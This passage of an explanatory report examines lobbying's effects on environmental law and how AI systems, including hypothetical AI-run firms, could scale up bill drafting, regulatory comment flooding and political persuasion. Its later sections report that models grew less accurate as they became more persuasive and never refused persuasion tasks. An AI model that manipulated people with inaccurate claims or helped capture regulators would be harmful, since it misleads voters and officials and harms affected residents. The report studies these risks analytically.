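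### Energy bills in Congress, 2007 to 2008

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015) examined the energy policies before the 110th US Congress. Kang tracked individual policies, whereas earlier researchers had mostly counted bills. A bill contains many provisions, and a provision can move from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed with one energy bill and became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Kang used software to compare the wording of bill sections and traced 538 policies through 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4%.

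Firms must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang estimated those amounts with a contest model whose players are four coalitions of firms and trade associations from coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables. Kang assumed that each coalition spends on a policy until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected benefit.

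Lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an estimated 0.05 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 points at most. These effects are small mainly because money makes little difference even without opposition. Opposing efforts explain only part of the result, since about 20% of the effect cancelled out where coalitions lobbied on both sides.

The table gives Kang's estimates for a coalition that lobbies alone, under the conditions most favourable to it. The stakes are the spending divided by the change in probability, which is how much the policy would have to be worth to the coalition for the spending to break even.

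| Spending | Cut in the chance of an opposed policy | Stake needed to break even | Rise in the chance of a favoured policy | Stake needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.12 points | $830,000 | 0.005 points | $20 million |
| $66,000 | 0.4 points | $17 million | 0.017 points | $390 million |
| $3 million | 1.2 points | $250 million | 0.05 points | $6 billion |

Increasing spending 45-fold, from $66,000 to $3 million, only triples the effect. The 1.2-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.5-point cut to no effect.

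By these estimates, defeating a policy is far cheaper than passing one. It is therefore cheaper for a firm to stop Congress from adopting a new environmental protection than to get an existing one repealed, since repeal requires passing a bill. A $3 million campaign for repeal would make sense only if the repeal were worth at least $6 billion. The gap may be partly a product of the model, though. When Kang tried a different formula for how spending affects enactment, the gap disappeared.

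Lobbying was still profitable because the policies were worth so much to the industries they affected. The average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Kang estimates an average return of between 137% and 152%, depending on the coalition, or a gain of roughly $1.40 on each dollar spent.

I would trust

 the returns less than the small effects, because they follow largely from Kang's assumption about the last dollar. If that dollar breaks even and earlier dollars did much more, the average return has to be high, whether or not the coalitions judged their spending well. There is some separate evidence that investors value lobbying. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that when Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, firms that had spent more on lobbying relative to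 their assets lost more of their share value.

Kang's model includes no environmental groups, because they spent only $35 million in those two years, while the energy sector spent $608 million. The model also covers only policies that members of Congress introduced, so if lobbyists persuaded a member not to propose a limit on mercury, that success would not appear in the data.

### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

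The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade emission permits, to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. It passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in those two years.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated what this money did in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019). They first had to find out which firms stood to gain or lose, and did not want to rely on the firms' public statements. Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. The price of a bet shows how likely traders think the event is. If the price implied that the bill's chances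 had risen by 10 percentage points, and a firm's shares fell by 1% in response, then passage would cost that firm about 10% of its value.

Firms with more to gain or lose spent more. Meng and Rode fitted a contest model to the spending and found that lobbying by expected losers was more effective than lobbying by expected gainers. The expected gainers spent more in total, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. Even so, lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passage from 55% to 42%. Earlier research had valued the climate damage that the bill would have prevented at $467 billion worldwide, so the 13-point drop amounts to an expected loss of about $60 billion.

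Meng and Rode could not tell why the losers did better, but suggest they may have been better at organising, gathering information about the bill's effects, or lobbying on related issues. The losers were also defending existing law, so the result fits Kang's finding that blocking is easier.

The 55% is an estimate of what would have happened without lobbying, and nobody can check it. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other reasons people give for the bill's failure, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The abstract of a related paper listed under Rode reports a drop of up to 12 points, an expected cost of $45 billion and average returns to lobbying above 400%. The two estimates of the drop are close, but they come from much the same data and method.

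The 13-point fall is much larger than Kang's average of 0.05, but it also involved far more money. Suppose ten supporters and ten opponents each spent $35 million on a bill that had a 55% chance of passing without their lobbying. Kang's formula then gives it a 45% chance, a fall of about 10 points. If one lobby on each side spent $350 million instead, the fall would be only about 2 points, because in the formula the same money has more effect when it is split among more lobbies. These estimates extrapolate far beyond Kang's data, in which a coalition typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars per policy. Still, they suggest that the two studies disagree less than their headline numbers imply, and that lobbying matters most on the few bills that draw in firms from across the economy.

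### Why firms spend so little

Firms would probably spend much more on politics if they could buy law at these prices. Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when American campaign spending was about $200 million and the government decisions at stake were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that spending was still small relative to the stakes in the 2000 elections. Defence firms and their staff gave $13 million, while the government spent $134 billion on defence contracts. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the legal vehicle for donating to candidates. Only 4% of committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal maximum.

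Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most campaign giving is a form of consumption, meaning that people donate because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. The average individual gift in 2000 was about $115. Ansolabehere and colleagues also find little relationship between donations and legislators' votes after accounting for differences between the legislators and between their constituents.

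Their paper also includes an awkward case, Thomas Stratmann's estimate that without the sugar industry's donations, the House would have voted against sugar subsidies in 1985 by 210 to 203, instead of for them by 267 to 146. The donations came to $192,000, and the subsidy was worth about $1.1 billion a year to producers.

The lobbying contest shows how spending can be low even if money buys influence. In the example above, the firm won $1 billion by spending only $5,000 because nobody organised against it. Sugar consumers had similarly little reason to organise, since $1.1 billion a year came to only about $4 per American. Low spending can therefore mean either that money buys little influence or that opponents did not organise, and the total amount of money in politics does not show which.

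Firms also spend less on campaign donations than on lobbying. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2019) puts federal lobbying at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year and donations from political action committees at $200 million to $250 million. Even lobbying spending is small relative to the money at stake. Carmakers spent $70 million on lobbying in 2019, when the American market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars (Matt Lerner 2020, *Informational Lobbying*). *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang 2015) estimates that the energy policies of 2007 and 2008 were worth more than $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million.

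Kang's steeply diminishing returns would explain this. If the first $66,000 has a third of the effect of $3 million, a firm can earn a high return on what it spends and still have no reason to spend more. Kang also suspects that access is scarce. Research that Kang cites found that lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose 24% of their revenue when that senator leaves office, so clients seem to pay for a relationship as well as expertise.

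### The pull of existing law

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors chose 98 policy issues at random and followed them from 1999 to 2002, interviewing the main advocates. According to Kang's summary of their book, lobbying generally had little effect. Having more resources was only modestly associated with success, and only when the better-funded side was defending the status quo. Officials have limited attention, so they never consider most proposals. Opponents can block the rest by winning at any one veto point, from the committee to the president's desk. They can also easily argue that nobody knows what the change will do.

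Kang's data show the same inertia. Only two of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007 and 2008 became law in the next four years. Both were meant to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the views of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups. Holding the other two groups' views constant, it found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on the outcome, while those of affluent Americans and of interest groups had a substantial effect.

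Critics replied that middle-income and affluent citizens usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. This is a serious objection to the popular claim that the rich always win. It is a weaker objection to the finding about interest groups, which matters more here because a firm's lobbyists may want something that neither group of citizens has an opinion on.

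Reviewers of the lobbying research draw cautious conclusions. Lerner is 80% confident that well-funded groups are in general no more likely to succeed than their poorer opponents, and 70% confident that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for one. Bombardini and Trebbi decline to say whether lobbying is good or bad for the public on balance. They point out that firms often lobby to keep the law as it is, and when they succeed, researchers have no change to observe.

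### When influence gets cheaper

AI systems can do some of a lobbyist's research, drafting and monitoring at a fraction of the cost of human staff. The effect on a lobbying contest depends on whose costs fall. The table applies a 90% cut in lobbying costs to the earlier example of a firm with $1 billion at stake and a million residents with $5,000 each at stake.

| Whose costs fall to a tenth | Firm's chance against united residents | Firm's chance against separate residents |
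|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 16.7% | 99.9995% |
| Both sides' | 16.7% | 99.9995% |
| Only the firm's | 66.7% | 99.99995% |
| Only the residents' | 2.0% | 99.995% |

If both sides' costs fall tenfold, V1/c1 and V2/c2 both rise tenfold and the odds don't change. Each side spends as many dollars as before and produces ten times as much lobbying. If only the firm's costs fall, its chance of winning rises from one in six to two in three. For residents who act separately, even a tenfold fall in their own costs barely helps, because their problem is free riding. AI tools that helped them organise would help them far more than tools that wrote their letters.

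The simple contest probably overstates the value of a cost advantage. It assumes that influence grows in proportion to effort, whereas Kang estimates that ten times as much lobbying has less than twice the effect. If two sides start out even and one gains a tenfold cost advantage, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 91% in the simple contest, but to 66% with Kang's diminishing returns.

Cheaper lobbying also makes lower-stakes provisions worth lobbying over. At Kang's rate, a $3 million campaign to block a provision pays for itself only if the provision would cost the firm at least $250 million. If the same campaign cost $300,000, the threshold would be $25 million, which might be the cost of new equipment at a single large plant. For a firm trying to get a provision passed, the threshold would fall from $6 billion to $600 million. The average policy that directly affected the coal coalition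 was worth $1.8 billion to it, so campaigns for looser rules that used to lose money would become profitable.

A fall in lobbying costs matters even if it is the same for both sides. The odds in each contest stay the same, but firms enter more contests. Many of the new ones concern provisions that cost each resident a few dollars, and residents are least likely to organise over those.

Large AI-run firms would weaken some of the constraints that limit lobbying today. They would spend less on staff time and on finding out which provisions exist and what they are worth. They might also have more to gain. If a firm ten times the size gains ten times as much from a looser environmental limit, that improves its odds as much as a tenfold cut in costs. If one firm came to own most of an industry, it would also keep most of the benefit of its own lobbying and would not need to wait for competitors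 to share the cost.

Other limits would remain. Congress would have as many veto points as before, and easier drafting would not give committees more time. If officials received ten times as many briefs, they might rely more on people they already trusted, which would make established relationships more valuable. Firms would still oppose one another, as General Electric and the oil companies did over Waxman-Markey. Voters could still punish legislators on issues they cared about, but Lerner thinks it somewhat more likely than not that lobbying works better when the public is paying no attention. The definition of a generator in the Acid Rain Program is the kind of issue the public ignores, and an agency settled it without a vote in Congress.

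## Changing statutes: bill drafting, campaign money and persuasion

A firm that wants to loosen a statute has to find the provision that costs it money, draft new wording, get a legislator to sponsor it and win enough votes. It may also pay for election campaigns and try to persuade the public. Two campaigns, both run by people, show how much of this is desk work software could do and how much depends on relationships and money.

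### The fracking exemption of 2005

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid underground to crack rock or coal so that oil or gas flows out. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 requires EPA to regulate "underground injection", but for two decades neither EPA nor the states applied this requirement to fracking. In 1994 an environmental law group, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, asked EPA to withdraw its approval of Alabama's injection programme because it did not regulate fracking. EPA refused, arguing that the Act covered only wells whose "principal function" was injection.

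A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues*. The Act defined underground injection as "the subsurface emplacement of fluids by well injection", and the court thought fracking obviously fitted that definition. The ruling covered only wells that extract methane from Alabama's coal beds. But the same reasoning could have applied to every fracked well in the country, so the industry needed Congress to change the definition.

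The wording seems to have come from the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, which Congress approved in 1935 to coordinate the policies of oil-producing states. A third of its members come from the industry, according to Inside Climate News, and it called its lobbying "education". *Jeff Sessions, Trump's Attorney General Pick, Introduced First Bill to Exempt Fracking* (2016), published by DeSmog, an outlet that campaigns on climate change, traces the idea to a model resolution the commission had by 1997. Senators Jeff Sessions of Alabama and James Inhofe of Oklahoma introduced an exemption bill in 1999. About two weeks later, the commission sent governors a memo headed "Immediate Action Needed", with a template letter for their states' members of Congress. The bill never passed, but the commission later took credit for its language.

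The exemption became known as the "Halliburton loophole", after an oil services company that sells fracking fluids. Halliburton lobbied for it while Dick Cheney was chief executive, and in 2001 Cheney became vice president and led a task force on energy policy. Soraghan (2025), in *Cheney helped ignite fracking boom. Did he also create a loophole?*, finds Cheney's role unclear and notes that the task force's report did not explicitly ask for an exemption. Inside Climate News' *EPA Administrator Christine Todd Whitman Fracking Memo to Vice President Dick Cheney* says the task force did recommend one. The task force probably dropped the recommendation from a draft, which may explain the disagreement. Whitman wrote her memo on 4 May 2001, about two weeks before the report came out, and urged Cheney to limit the recommendation to coal beds because nobody yet knew what a broader exemption would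 do.

In 2004 EPA published a study that helped supporters of the exemption. EPA reported no confirmed case of contamination from fracking coal beds and said no further research was needed, although it had not examined other kinds of rock and had found little documentation of the effects of fracking fluids. Representative Henry Waxman had already asked EPA why it had changed technical data sent to Congress in a way that played down the risk, according to *Contradictions in EPA Statements on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2002).

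The exemption finally passed as part of a much larger energy bill, which reused the text of a bill that had failed in the previous Congress. Opponents had noticed the exemption, and House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Committee Marks Up Energy Legislation* (2005) announced two amendments. Diana DeGette's would have kept EPA's authority and sent its study to the National Academy of Sciences for review, and Hilda Solis's would have banned injecting diesel into drinking water sources. The House passed the bill 249 to 183 in April with the exemption still in it.

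Opponents did better when House and Senate negotiators merged the two chambers' bills. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Major Differences Between Energy Conference Report and House-Passed Bill* (2005) lists what the negotiators removed, including oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and legal protection for makers of MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted drinking water. On fracking, opponents won an exception for diesel. The enacted paragraph, in a 551-page act, excludes fracking fluids "other than diesel fuels" from the definition of underground injection.

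The diesel exception did little at first. Companies injected more than 32 million gallons of diesel, or fluids containing it, in 19 states between 2005 and 2009, according to an investigation by three House Democrats. EPA issued guidance on diesel permits only in 2014, and a year later it had received no applications.

The harm done by the exemption is harder to measure. Marusic (2023), in *How the Halliburton Loophole lets fracking companies pollute water with no oversight*, reports a study that counted 282 million pounds of hazardous chemicals used in fracking from 2014 to 2021 that the Act would otherwise have covered. That figure is the amount companies used, so it doesn't show how much reached anyone's tap water. Soraghan (2015), in *The fracking ‘loophole’ that just keeps growing*, adds that the exemption does not affect the Clean Air Act or other environmental laws, and that EPA can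 still penalise a company that pollutes drinking water.

The 1997 ruling had made wider regulation of fracking likely, and Congress's exemption ended that prospect. Industry representatives say there was nothing to exempt fracking from, and they are right that EPA had never regulated it under the Act outside Alabama. Alabama's experience gives some idea of what wider regulation would have cost. After the state adopted fracking rules, companies there still submitted thousands of proposals to frack coal beds. Some had to buy tap water to meet the rules, and industry representatives warned that doing this nationwide would raise costs and make drillers compete with towns for water.

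The industry won the exemption eight years after the ruling. Since 2009, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to repeal it, but none has become law. A repeal bill must pass the same veto points that delayed the exemption.

### The European Union's sustainability omnibus

The European Union weakened two newer laws in about a year. One, from 2022, required companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other, from 2024, required large companies to look for and address environmental damage and human rights abuses in their supply chains, and to adopt a plan to align their business with the Paris climate agreement. The climate plan requirement came close to a habitability protection, though neither law capped emissions.

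Business groups complained about the cost, and a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, gave their complaint official support. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed an "omnibus", a single package amending several laws. In October the heads of TotalEnergies and Siemens, writing on behalf of 46 companies, went further and asked the leaders of France and Germany to have the supply chain law abolished. The American and Qatari governments also pressed for repeal or deep cuts, and warned about Europe's gas supply.

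The European Parliament rejected a compromise by 318 votes to 309 that October. Three weeks later the centre-right group passed deeper cuts by 382 to 249, with votes from parties further to the right. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text in December, and the governments gave it final approval in February 2026.

| | Before the omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report on sustainability | Most companies with over 250 staff, and many smaller listed ones | Companies with over 1,000 staff and €450 million in turnover |
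| Who must check their supply chains | Companies with over 1,000 staff and €450 million in turnover | Companies with over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Climate plan | Adopt one and carry it out | No duty under the supply chain law |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rules | Left to each country's law |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

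Opponents, including hundreds of campaign groups and some investors and companies, kept the supply chain law in place. They also defeated the Commission's plan to limit most checks to direct suppliers, which would have missed many of the mines and plantations where the worst harm happens. Companies that still have to report must cover their effects on the world as well as the world's effects on their profits.

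Kang's estimates for the US Congress suggest that changing the law is much harder than blocking a change. But the EU omnibus passed quickly, partly because there was little settled practice to undo. The supply chain law did not yet apply to any company, and in April 2025 the EU had delayed it by another year. The Commission also saved time by skipping a full impact assessment and an open public consultation, which the European Ombudsman later criticised as maladministration.

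### Finding the bill and writing the words

People did every job in these campaigns. The table sets out how much of each job AI systems can do by late 2026.

| Job | Human lobbyists | AI systems | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bills | Read bills and track committees | Search every bill and flag the relevant ones | Deciding what the firm wants, unless it has delegated that too |
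| Drafting | Write amendments and model bills | Write and compare many versions | A legislator to introduce the text |
| Finding sponsors | Use contacts built up over years | Rank legislators and draft letters to them | Meetings, trust and favours |
| Funding campaigns | Choose candidates and raise money | Suggest candidates and ask donors for money | Candidates, and a person or company that may lawfully give |
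| Moving opinion | Advertise, canvass and brief reporters | Hold large numbers of conversations at once | An audience willing to talk |

Nay tested the first job in January 2023. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its own business, and asked whether the bill might affect the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right in 70.9%, so the model was only slightly useful. Its predecessor was right in 52.2%, which is below that baseline.

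The letters the model then wrote were less convincing. In the first, for the drug company Alkermes, it wrote to a bill's sponsor that the company supported government negotiation of drug prices. Nay then restated that the company wanted to maximise its profits, and instructed the model to present the company's preferred changes as serving broader goals. The second letter still endorsed the bill but proposed that negotiators take account of research and marketing costs, which would tend to keep prices up. Hiding a motive this way is ordinary lobbying and generally legal.

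Newer tools search far more text. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes an AI agent with a database of more than 80,000 bill summaries. Given a policy issue, it returns a ranked list of relevant bills. The tool was built for political scientists, but a firm could search in the same way for bills that mention its products.

Working out who gains and who loses is harder. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, tested models on this using laws and proposals about AI, with 679 cases labelled by people. They asked which of 34 kinds of actor, such as chipmakers or regulators, a measure would affect. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses affected actors or flags unaffected ones. A model not trained on past cases scored 0.39, and a small open model trained on them reached 0.62. An untrained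 model scored 0.77 on whether a measure would help or harm an actor.

Models did little or no better at predicting whether a measure would pass than a simple rule based only on where the measure came from. The rule scored 0.86 on balanced accuracy, where guessing earns 0.5. A model that read only the measure scored 0.80, and one also given information about earlier events scored 0.89. Le and colleagues mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably do better. Even a score of 0.62 could be useful to a firm scanning thousands of bills, because a lawyer could quickly throw out the false alarms.

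Drafting a bill is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay calls small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests "microlegislation". In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI could produce it in bulk. Their example of microlegislation by humans is a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for it to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

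Sanders and Schneier divide the work into three technical steps. First, a language model trained on past bills and amendments proposes small changes to a text. It also predicts whether a human reader would see each one as important, since a change that nobody notices is more likely to pass. Next, an economic model estimates what each change would be worth to the client. This is the hardest step, because software has to turn legal wording into costs and revenues. Finally, a model of the links between legislators, donors, agencies and lobby groups identifies whom to approach, for instance by estimating whether a donation of a given size would change a vote.

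The last step is based on McKay's study of 564 amendments to the Obama health care bill in a Senate committee. McKay compared the amendments with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups and found that some groups' comments had turned directly into amendments, and that donations to committee members raised an amendment's chances. Ansolabehere and colleagues saw little link between donations and votes, but many of the votes in that research were floor votes in Congress, which get more attention from voters and reporters than committee amendments do.

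The fracking exemption looks like microlegislation, since a few words in one definition removed a whole industry practice from a federal programme. Opponents found the paragraph and explained publicly what it would do, but they still lost most of the fight because it was part of a bill that many members wanted for other reasons. So a firm may not need to disguise its change, as in the first step, if it can attach it to a large enough bill. AI can also help opponents. A group with few staff could have a model read all 551 pages of the bill overnight and list every changed definition.

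Sanders and Schneier expect AI to affect lobbying most by increasing its scale. Lobbyists usually concentrate on Congress or a single state, but a firm using AI could follow fifty state legislatures and many city councils, where winning a seat may cost tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions. Sanders and Schneier also think people will still have to provide the access and money, so AI would mainly help those who are already influential.

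### Letters to legislators

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could be reached without a lobbyist. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,100 American state legislators. Students wrote some, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. The emails took positions on six issues, including guns, health care and taxes. Legislators' offices replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points.

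A reply shows that the office treated the email as coming from a real constituent, but Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether the emails changed any votes. The emails also carried the names of invented constituents, which would be impersonation if a firm did it. A firm writing honestly in its own name would be one company among many, so it would have a reason to get real employees, suppliers and customers to write. AI could draft a different letter for each of them.

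### The right to petition and the duty to register

Companies, like individuals, have a First Amendment right to petition, so Congress can require lobbyists to disclose their work but cannot ban lobbying. An AI-run firm with human owners would presumably have the same right, because the petitioner is the company, whatever tools it uses.

It is less certain that an AI-run firm would have to disclose its lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that lobbies for itself has to register only if at least one of its employees is a lobbyist and its lobbying costs exceed a threshold ($16,000 a quarter in 2025). The Act defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An AI system is not an individual in this sense, so on a literal reading, a company whose software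 emailed every member of Congress might have no lobbyist and therefore no duty to register.

The 20% test can miss lobbying that AI drafts, even when a person signs every letter. A full-time company lawyer works about 520 hours in three months, so the lawyer meets the test by spending 104 of them on lobbying. Researching and writing 50 letters at three hours each would take 150 hours, enough to count as a lobbyist. If AI drafts the letters and the lawyer spends ten minutes checking each one, the total falls to a little over eight hours, and the lawyer no longer meets the test. Congress would receive the same 50 letters, but the public register might not show them.

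In 2023, Nay asked how to amend disclosure law. One answer would be to count contacts or spending instead of human hours. Most large companies would have to register even without this change, because they also employ people who meet legislators in person. The change would matter more for smaller firms and for an AI-run firm with few employees.

### Election money and the AI industry

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations from spending their own money to support or oppose candidates, if they act independently of the candidates' campaigns. Corporations still cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office. Soon after the ruling, a lower court allowed groups that only spend independently to accept unlimited donations, and these groups became known as super PACs.

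The ruling's reasoning would cover most AI-run firms, because the Court said that political speech does not lose protection when the speaker is a corporation. But the Court also described corporations as "associations of citizens". That phrase does not easily fit a company with no human members, which Bayern thinks is possible, and a court could use it to treat such a company differently. The argument would be weaker for a firm with even one human owner. Some states are trying to limit corporate political spending by redefining the powers they grant to companies.

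AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The companies spend less on lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Their combined total is far less than the energy sector was spending when Kang studied it.

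People run all of these companies and decide how they spend the money. Most of the spending concerns rules for AI, not pollution, and part of it funds opposing sides. Still, it shows how quickly a new industry can become a large political donor. AI companies also want power plants approved faster, which involves them in environmental law.

### Changing people's minds

Since 2025, researchers have run very large experiments on how well AI systems persuade people about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people in Britain who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved ratings by about 12 points on average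 compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same kind of model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to pack its replies with facts and evidence helped much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Training also helped. When the researchers added software to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model that could run on a laptop, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a firm would not need the most advanced AI to run a persuasion campaign.

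In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
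| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

No individual debater or online worker beat the AI's average. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. American law rarely punishes false claims about policy made to voters, so requiring an AI campaigner to obey the law would not by itself make it truthful.

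The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If 5% of a state's adults had one such conversation with an AI, average opinion in the state would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. A campaign in the week before a vote might therefore help a firm, but one conversation per person would do little to protect a law the following year.

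The larger difficulty is getting people to talk at all. The researchers paid participants, who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and few people would talk to a cement company for that long. None of the experiments tested legislators or their staff, who hear from lobbyists every day and may be harder to persuade. AI developers' own rules may not stop such campaigns. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study with 12,988 participants, chatbots never refused when the researchers told them to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage.

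AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models talked with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Fact-heavy arguments were the best way to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

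For environmental law, this last result may matter more than the shifts in opinion. The residents in the lobbying contest already know that smoke is bad for them, but they lose because each leaves the work to the others. A system that could get a fifth more of them to sign a petition would ease that problem, though signing takes far less effort than joining a campaign or paying for one. A firm could use the same methods on its employees and customers, and would usually have more money than the residents to spend on reaching people.

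## Changing rules inside agencies: evidence, comments, exemptions and permits

Agencies set most of the numerical limits that bind firms, so a firm that wants a looser limit can often get it without a vote in Congress. For air quality, Congress usually leaves the numbers to EPA. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and EPA works out how much ozone or soot that allows.

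### How a statute becomes a limit

To write a rule, agency staff first find out what the polluting equipment emits, which controls exist and what they cost. They draft a proposal, which the White House reviews. The agency then publishes it for notice and comment, when anyone may submit comments and the agency must consider them. State or local officials usually apply the final rule to each plant through permits.

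Staff depend on the industry for much of this. The firm owns the plant, so it knows how the plant runs in winter and what a new filter would cost. Engineers who understand cement kilns have mostly worked for cement companies, and many who join an agency later go back. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators who know much less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them.

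A firm can also gain by supplying too much information. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article (cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a 2026 study of public comments). An agency has to answer every significant comment, because a court may throw out a rule if the agency ignored one. Commenters therefore have little reason to be brief, and groups with few staff struggle to keep up once the file runs to thousands of pages.

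Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes agencies then made. They found that agencies tended to move their rules towards what business commenters wanted, but found no such effect for other commenters. This shows that businesses had influence, but it does not prove that they had captured the agencies, because they may have sent better evidence.

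AI makes Wagner's problem worse because it reduces the work of writing a comment much more than the work of judging one. Suppose an AI-run cement firm files 2,000 pages of objections to a new limit, all accurate and relevant. An official who reads 40 pages an hour needs 50 hours to read them, and more time to check the figures. The agency can use AI to summarise the pages, but an official still has to decide which objections are right.

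### Stigler's theory and the problem of proof

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Stigler's account, an industry offers politicians votes and money in exchange for keeping out competitors, propping up prices or handing out subsidies. It meets little resistance, for the reasons that Olson gave. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's line to technology companies.

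One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks helped farmers and took business from railways, especially on short routes. States with more farm trucks allowed heavier loads, and so did states where rail journeys were long and trucks competed less with the railways. States with better roads also set higher limits, as one would expect if officials cared about road damage, so private interests explained only part of the pattern.

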